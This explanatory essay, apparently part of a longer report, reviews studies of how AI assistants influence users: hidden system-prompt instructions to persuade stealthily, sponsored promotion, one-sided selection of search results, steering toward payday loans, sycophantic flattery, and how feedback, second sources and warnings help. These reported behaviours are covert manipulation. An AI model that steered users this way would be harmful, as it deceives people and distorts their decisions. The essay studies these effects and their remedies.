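An assistant's owner can steer it more directly through the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt for its "white genocide" claims in May 2025.

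Velez and colleagues tested a much subtler instruction in their experiment on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The 3,160 participants were registered voters, about three-quarters of them from California, and their assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a stealth version of the assistant, which could argue against their position at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant, as did the remaining 632, who then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

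The stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth version would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Stealth persuasion had few chances to work. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the stealth group, and after five weeks a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned.

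Rarity explains only part of the weak effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx0.07.$$

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The stealth arguments had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

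The strength of people's initial opinions made little clear difference. The stealth effect did not vary with how far someone started from the middle of the scale. In one analysis, the open conversation moved people with more extreme opinions somewhat less, but that difference was not reliable after the researchers excluded participants who had started neutral. We can infer little about the patient from these results, because a person can strongly support basic income and know almost nothing about it, and because differences between groups are hard to detect when the stealth effect is this small.

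Participants with the stealth assistant rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on bias, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An owner who steers users may therefore lose some of them. But these participants had weeks of conversations in which to notice a pattern, while the patient may ask about ALT only once. The participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion.

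### When the user brings up the subject

An assistant with hidden instructions about follow-up tests would face neither of these obstacles, because the patient brings up the subject herself and gets a full answer.

An earlier test on the same platform comes closer to her situation. For nine days in July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media and mental health with one of two randomly assigned versions of the assistant. One version was instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other to give a balanced account. Neither was to reveal its instructions.

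The one-sided version made attitudes 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the balanced version did. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The difference was 0.101 three weeks later and 0.03 at nine weeks, when it could have been due to chance. The initial effect was about five times that of the stealth arguments on basic income and about half that of the open conversation, though the questions differed.

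The one-sided assistant was also instructed to encourage users to turn on web search, then word its queries to find evidence of benefits and feature the results that supported those benefits. A user who asked for evidence could receive real studies, all selected to support one side. To someone with no other source, following those links would look like an independent check.

The longest-lasting effect was on whether people agreed that scientists consider social media harmful. Eight weeks after the first measurement, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree. Few people could judge what scientists think from their own experience, so this item is more like a question about liver enzymes than the others are. But it was only one of five items, and by the final survey its effect was no longer statistically significant either.

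The researchers did not preregister this test. Because they paid people to discuss the subject, the test doesn't show how often ordinary users would raise it. Participants already knew a good deal about social media and could hear about it anywhere, so the effect might be larger on an unfamiliar subject. It might be smaller if users had more at stake and read more carefully. The test also didn't measure participants' behavior.

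### Commercial interest

Advertising in assistants grew quickly during 2026. By October, ChatGPT's advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 companies had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which helps pay for free access. The advertisements appear on the Free and Go plans and match the current conversation (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). In the European Union, users who consent to personalised advertising also let OpenAI draw on earlier chats (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). Google places labelled advertisements beside the answers in its AI Mode. In October it announced an expansion to ten more countries and, in the United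 States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*).

OpenAI says it labels ads and that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate systems for choosing ads and writing replies. If that separation holds, the ads are not steering, because users can see that someone paid for them.

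OpenAI tries to keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations, but the patient might still see one. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that in August the company began to allow some advertisements for health products. It had changed its rules four times since March.

The separation matters because an answer persuades far more than a paid placement does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

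| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

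(The last column counts people who noticed no bias as 0%.)

Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made no clear difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. When it did, labels and a warning reduced its effect by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and described the others briefly and flatly, with caveats. Treating the alternatives this way predicted people's choices better than praise did, although the researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally. If an assistant steered the patient toward an expensive test in this way, she might never notice how little it had told her about the cheaper one.

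The participants lost little. The sponsored books were no worse on average, and people chose to keep their book instead of a $1 bonus about equally often in every group. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online, so they had no competing source. The effect may be smaller when people can read reviews.

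Promotion does more harm when the sponsored product is worse. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which a travel assistant's instructions mentioned that certain airlines were sponsors. Sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, while comparable unsponsored flights cost $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%.

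This defence is simple, but it only works if the user knows to ask for a table and can read it. Most people can compare two prices, but the patient may not know which columns a comparison of follow-up tests should contain. In another part of the study, users described money troubles to models instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The ten models promoted such loans in 95.8% of 1,000 replies, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These tests show that the models follow such instructions, but they don't show whether any major assistant has been given them.

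In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,536 answers that assistants gave to real shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. These figures don't show that money influenced the recommendations. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a shopper who asks once can't tell a paid preference from a random one.

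### One lean across many users

A lean too small to matter much to one person can matter when an assistant gives similar answers to millions, because the errors no longer cancel out. Suppose that advisers differ in when they would repeat a liver test, and that their leans average zero with a standard deviation of one week. If 10,000 patients each ask a different adviser and the leans are independent, the standard deviation of the average lean across patients is

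$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=0.01\text{ weeks}.$$

If they all ask the same assistant, the figure is a full week. Each patient can expect advice no worse than before, but clinics may now see thousands of people too early or too late. Real doctors fall somewhere in between, because they learn from the same guidelines and share some leanings.

Competition between assistants reduces the problem if their leans differ, as they did for religion. With independent leans of standard deviation $\sigma$ and market shares $w_i$, the average lean has a standard deviation of

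$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Five assistants with equal shares would bring it down to 45% of $\sigma$. But Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that OpenAI's models have 77% of the market. At least 77% of $\sigma$ would then remain, however varied the other models were.

Most questions aren't asked by millions of people, though. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Their estimate of a 1-point change in votes could matter in a close election, but its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so there may have been no change. A model's lean also matters less when users hear other views later or when the effect fades before they act, but a patient who decides the next morning doesn't have time for either.

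Uniform answers have advantages too. If the assistant leans toward the better choice, millions of people benefit. A shared lean is also easier to find. Israelsen and colleagues found one by swapping two religions in a sentence, whereas questioning 10,000 doctors in 182 ways would be impractical.

### Developers' rules and the measurements

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, barred an assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 27% of hypothetical replies and disclosed a view of its own in only 9% of those. This doesn't prove that the model broke the rule, because some of the criticism was probably deserved. On policy questions, it followed the user far more than its own choice, so sycophancy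 seems to be the greater risk there.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of political balance. As Pradhan and colleagues describe them, a model argues for each side in Anthropic's test and answers slanted versions of the same question in OpenAI's. All six models could argue either side almost equally well, including Grok, which often overrode users who asked for help. A model can therefore pass a test of written arguments and still lean when it gives advice. Claude Sonnet 5 was restrained on policy, as a developer concerned about political balance would want, but took sides more readily on etiquette and software. The researchers found no comparable public test for moral advice, the subject on which every model pushed hardest.

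In its advertising rules, OpenAI promises to label advertisements and keep them separate from the answers. The book experiment suggests that separation matters much more, because labels had little effect when the chatbot itself was selling. Users can't see whether the advertising system is separate from the one that writes the answers. An outside auditor could look for signs of a breach by asking the same questions many times on plans with and without advertisements. The auditor would then check whether advertisers' products appear more often in answers on the plans with advertisements.

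## Checking an answer: feedback, second sources and warnings

Unlike an auditor, who can ask an assistant the same question hundreds of times, the patient with the red line asks about her ALT once. She might have learned how far to trust the assistant from its answers to her other questions, but only if she found out which of those answers were wrong.

### Learning how far to trust an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a real billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. The questions were so hard that students in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as by guessing.

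Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In some versions participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they never did. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

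The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
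| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

(The rows for the third experiment leave out people who saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.)

The second experiment comes closest to the patient's situation, because its participants were unsure and never learned who had been right. An adviser that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90%. Feedback helped in the first experiment, but not enough. After seeing an adviser fail four times in a row, 61% of unsure participants still followed it, even though the questions had two options and that record was a good reason to pick the option the adviser had not recommended. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

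In the third experiment, every participant began with a correct answer, held with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Without feedback, 48% gave up their answer when the adviser had always been wrong before, and 38% did when it had always been right. That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive. Feedback made people much more wary of the adviser that had always been wrong. It also made them more willing to follow the one that had always been right, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer. Feedback is useful on average because it shows how reliable an adviser usually is, but it doesn't show which of the adviser's answers is wrong.

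Participants without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were no less likely to follow it later. They seem to have doubted particular answers without doubting the assistant in general. Even people who had received feedback couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose, which matters if an owner has told an assistant to steer its users.

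### When the truth has an advantage

Across the four experiments, true claims persuaded much better than false ones only when the listener was confident. Jones and colleagues estimated that telling the truth gave the AI an advantage of about 1 percentage point when the listener was 50% confident in her own answer, and about 17 points when she was 90% confident. The advantage grew mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. The patient has no such confidence, so a false explanation of her ALT may persuade her about as well as a true one. Confidence is also a poor guide to who is right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

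The advantage appeared only in conversation. When the AI merely stated that an answer was correct, confident people were as likely to accept a false hint as a true one. Discussion may give people a chance to find the weak point in a bad argument. Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the adviser, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better. The AI also succeeded more often when it flattered the participant early in the conversation, but the researchers did not randomise flattery, and in the StormShield experiment praise seemed to make an assistant less persuasive.

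In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. The AI's lead was already large in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. A good record then helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. But the human advisers were ordinary participants defending an answer the researchers had assigned them. Even when that answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the patient would weigh an assistant against her doctor. Human advisers were clearly more persuasive when they argued for a true answer, persuading 65% of people, than when they argued for a false one, persuading 33%. The AI's figures were 78% and 63%, a difference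 that could be due to chance.

These experiments made mistakes more likely in some ways, because participants earned nothing for correct answers, couldn't look anything up, and had an adviser that was instructed to lie. An ordinary assistant is right about most common questions, so a user who keeps trusting it without feedback will usually do well. The danger is that the user would trust it just as much on a subject where it is usually wrong.

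### Which questions give feedback

Someone who asks for directions, a spreadsheet formula or a way to unjam a printer knows within minutes whether the answer worked. Other answers take much longer to test, or can't be tested at all. A taxpayer may hear about a wrong deduction a year later, or never, if the tax office doesn't check. A person who changes her diet on an assistant's advice may feel better for unrelated reasons, and a rejected job applicant can't tell whether the assistant's cover letter was to blame. Nobody will find out how a losing school board candidate would have voted, or whether a friend would have accepted a differently worded apology.

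People who ask an AI assistant medical questions often learn about its false alarms but not its false reassurances, because a patient usually contacts the clinic after a warning but not after being reassured. Someone who asks many such questions might reasonably conclude that the assistant warns too often and start to ignore its warnings, even though its reassurances were more dangerous.

Even a repeat test gives incomplete feedback. If the patient's ALT returns to normal after four weeks, she knows that the rise was temporary, but not whether it was caused by exercise, wine or tablets she has since finished. If an assistant had attributed the rise to wine, the normal result would seem to confirm that answer even if it was wrong.

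### Who checks, and when

A user who gets no feedback can still check another source before acting. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), who had also run the StormShield experiment, studied when people do this. They gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animal first recognised itself in a mirror. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. They earned £0.10 for each correct answer, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

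Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more in general checked outside sources less and more often asked the same chatbot further questions. They also did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People searched the web more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but that judgment was unreliable and often led them to reject correct answers.

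Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened were ones the chatbot had linked to in its answers. This is the share of visits, not the share of links followed, and the search button made it easy to look elsewhere. Searching may even have been the better check, since a chatbot's links usually support the answer it has just given. But the result suggests citations alone do little for a user who doesn't already intend to check.

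People who generally consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summary, got more answers right. The number of ordinary web pages they opened made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI can therefore be a good strategy, but their data don't establish this, because individuals did no better on questions where they used more AI sources than usual. People who consult several AI tools may be more skilled or careful. When the chatbot was wrong, which is when a second source is most needed, the link between using other AI sources and accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance.

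The finding about web search is just as easy to misread. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so participants who searched were likely to find pages containing the same error. People may also search more when a question seems hard, which would hide some of the benefit of searching.

### What happens when people do check

Spatharioti and colleagues asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of cars based on the ratio of cargo space to length, a task on which ordinary search worked well. Some used a search engine and others an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. For one car in the fifth pair, the AI tended to wrongly give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On that pair, 93% of the search-engine users and 47% of the AI users chose correctly.

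How people phrased their questions to the AI made a large difference. Of the 51 AI users, 30 asked a single question about the fifth pair, usually by pasting in the whole task, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and followed it. The 11 people who broke the task into at least four simple questions all got correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again to check it. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

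A second experiment, with 120 people and the older model GPT-3, tested whether a visible sign of uncertainty would prompt people to check. The tool highlighted a number in red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the question where the AI tended to err, accuracy was 26% without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting. Also marking high-confidence numbers in green made little further difference (58%). People improved mainly because they asked a follow-up question after seeing a number in red.

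The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers had given the model the correct figures for everything except the first query about the difficult pair, so a second query was likely to return the truth. They also ran the experiments in 2023 with models now long out of date, and a current assistant would probably know the size of a car. It may still make errors on harder subjects with high confidence, in which case the red warning for low confidence would not appear.

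In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Nahar, Lee and colleagues put search results next to AI answers to everyday factual questions. Their 560 American participants rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and some had to run a search themselves.

| Average rating | No search results | Three results shown | Participant searched |
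|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with a subtle falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answers with an obvious falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of false answers without making them doubt true ones, and those who searched for themselves became more confident in the true ones. The effects were modest, and people with search results still rated subtle falsehoods as more accurate than inaccurate. About nine in ten sets of results contained the right answer, and the researchers had filled in a sensible query for participants. In the earlier experiments on new news stories, where good sources were scarcer and people wrote their own queries, searching raised belief in false articles.

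### How much a second source adds

A second source protects the patient only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two sources estimate how many weeks she can wait before a repeat test. Their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and $r$ is the correlation between them. If she averages the two estimates, the variance of the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2r\sigma^2}{4}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

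If the errors are unrelated, $r=0$ and half the variance remains, so a typical error of 1 week falls to about 0.71 weeks. If $r=0.8$, 90% of the variance remains and the typical error is still 0.95 weeks. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps. With $n$ sources, the remaining share is $(1+(n-1)r)/n$, which never falls below $r$, so 15 sources with a correlation of 0.8 still leave 81% of the variance. A bias that all the sources share doesn't shrink.

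Many of her questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether she needs to see a doctor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two assistants are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of questions and are right in 99% of those cases. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, there is a 60% chance that the other is wrong too. They then agree on 92% of questions, but their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right only from 90% to about 93%. Disagreement is more informative, because it means that one of them is wrong and that she should ask someone else.

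**A second AI model** often repeats the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the overlap may grow as assistants improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

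These figures don't give the value of $r$ in the formula, because they describe which wrong answer models give when they fail. They also don't mean that models always fail together, since at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions. A user who consulted several would often have seen the right answer, but she would have needed some way to recognise it. The models' confidence may not help her. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and their shared wrong answers tended to be confident. The sample was small, and in one comparison with only 12 shared errors, the overlap could have been due to chance.

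**Reading the pages that the assistant cited** catches a different kind of mistake. If the assistant misread a hospital's page about ALT, the patient can find the error by reading the page, provided she can understand it. If the page itself is wrong, the assistant has probably copied its mistake, and comparing the two won't expose it. Checking the citations also can't show what the assistant left out, because an assistant that searched only for evidence on one side can still cite each page accurately. A search in the patient's own words is a better test for omissions.

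**A clinician's** mistakes are likely to be more independent of the assistant's, at least about the facts of the case. The assistant may have missed the patient's new tablets because she didn't mention them, while her doctor has the prescription on file. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, a simple average of their answers would leave 60% of the error variance. She would do better to give the doctor more weight, since he knows more about her. But both may rely on the same guideline, so an error in it would affect both answers. Goldman's point that agreement counts only when the experts are partly independent applies to doctors as well as to AI models.

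### Do warnings work?

A warning is meant to make users more sceptical, but it gives them nothing to check the answer against. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning could be surprisingly effective. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively.

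The notice cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. Combining the results in points rather than percentages gave a reduction of about 2 on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this added no detectable protection. General trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, a change that could be due to chance.

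Orchinik and Rand caution that the result may not extend to factual beliefs. On contested political questions, a reader who suspects bias can recall arguments for the other side, but the patient knows no competing claims about liver enzymes. In the experiments on committed believers in conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect on their beliefs, which was a good outcome because the AI was right.

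Warnings about sycophancy have been less effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. Each person saw one of four banners above the chat: one with no message, one stating that the chatbot was AI, one warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one adding to that warning that such agreement can harm relationships.

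The sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably change how strongly participants believed they were in the right or whether they meant to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the warnings might have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

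A difference between the two kinds of warning may explain the results. Political persuasion works on opinions about the world, while a sycophantic chatbot tells people something pleasant about themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users may accept that a chatbot flatters people but doubt that it is flattering them. Participants warned about sycophancy also felt just as understood and cared for, and the flattery may work through those feelings. A frightened patient who wants to hear that her liver is fine could react the same way. Labels made little difference in the e-book experiment too.

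General education about AI has a mixed record as well. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson failed to reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", did better when the chatbot was wrong. They were no more likely to check its answers, so they may have been better at judging what they read. They could also have differed in education or ability.

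A warning that works can still do harm if it makes people doubt correct answers. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant is right 95% of the time on questions with two options, and 80% of users follow it. The others guess and are right half the time, so 86% of users get the right answer. A warning that halved the share who follow the assistant, whether it was right or wrong, would lower that figure to 68%. It would stop 2 users in 100 from following a wrong answer and 38 from following a right one. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings about misinformation made people find factual information less credible. A warning works better if it sends users to a good second source instead of back to their own guesses.

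### Comparing the remedies

The patient is vulnerable because she has no firm prior belief, no competing source and no feedback before she acts. Remedies differ in which of these they provide, and some provide none.

| Remedy | What it restores | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Nothing, but makes an echo less likely | Tests on AI models | Users may leave out useful facts |
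| Visible uncertainty | A competing source, if the user then looks for one | Accuracy doubled in one small experiment | Needless checks of correct answers |
| Disclosure and warnings | A prior about the assistant, not about the question | Strong for political persuasion, weak for sycophancy | Needless distrust of correct answers |
| A clinician's note with the result | A competing source before the user acts | Indirect | Clinicians' time, or a delay |
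| Publishing reliable material | A competing source for both the user and the assistant | Better answers from models trained on fact-checks | Finding the gap and keeping the page current |

The patient can word her question neutrally without losing any information if she gives the facts and leaves out her guesses. She could ask what might cause an ALT of 68 in someone who started a new tablet in March and drank wine at the weekend, without adding that it was probably the wine. The assistant then has no theory to agree with. Developers can also tell a model to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a test by Naveed and Fain, this reduced how often the model agreed with users' stated views from 71.7% to 54.8%. But people trusted that version less, so a company that cares about its ratings has a reason not to use it.

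The value of showing uncertainty depends on how well it picks out mistakes. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and it flags 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones as uncertain. It would flag 35 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about 16% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Users who checked every flagged answer would catch most of the mistakes but make 190 unnecessary checks. Users who grew tired of false alarms might stop checking. Those who couldn't check would doubt mostly correct answers. Hedging has its largest effect on people who start out unsure.

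**A clinician's note** would help the patient most if it arrived with the result. Suppose the assistant's advice is three weeks too long. Under the weighting rule, that error raises her estimate by 2.7 weeks when she has no other source, but by only about 0.6 weeks if she also has an accurate note from her doctor with four times the assistant's precision. The note has to address the red line specifically, not just her tests overall.

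Clinicians can't write such a note for every result before it appears, and holding results back would frustrate the large majority of patients who want them at once. A clinic could instead attach a standard explanation, written once, to common, mildly abnormal results, with advice on when to call and which medicines to mention. The explanation couldn't account for the patient's tablets, but it could tell her to ask about them, which a wrongly reassuring assistant doesn't do.

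Publishing reliable material helps even users who never check an answer, because the assistant may find it or learn from it. It also improves answers without the main drawback of warnings, which is that they make people doubt good answers too. But someone first has to notice that the material is missing. A maker of herbal sleep products has little reason to publish evidence that one of them harms the liver, and a charity that loses its web traffic to AI summaries has less money to publish it. Even if an accurate page exists, it doesn't help when the assistant's search tool can't reach it.

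None of the remedies in the table gives the patient feedback. Her clinic could provide it by automatically booking a repeat ALT test whenever a first result is mildly raised. She would then get a second result even if the assistant had told her not to worry, and so would patients who had never thought of calling. Many healthy people would have an extra blood test, and some would get another misleading red line. For questions where individual users never get feedback, developers or independent testers can check an assistant's answers against known outcomes and publish its error rate by subject. The patient could then find out how often it is wrong about liver tests before she relies on it, though she still wouldn't know whether tonight's answer is wrong.
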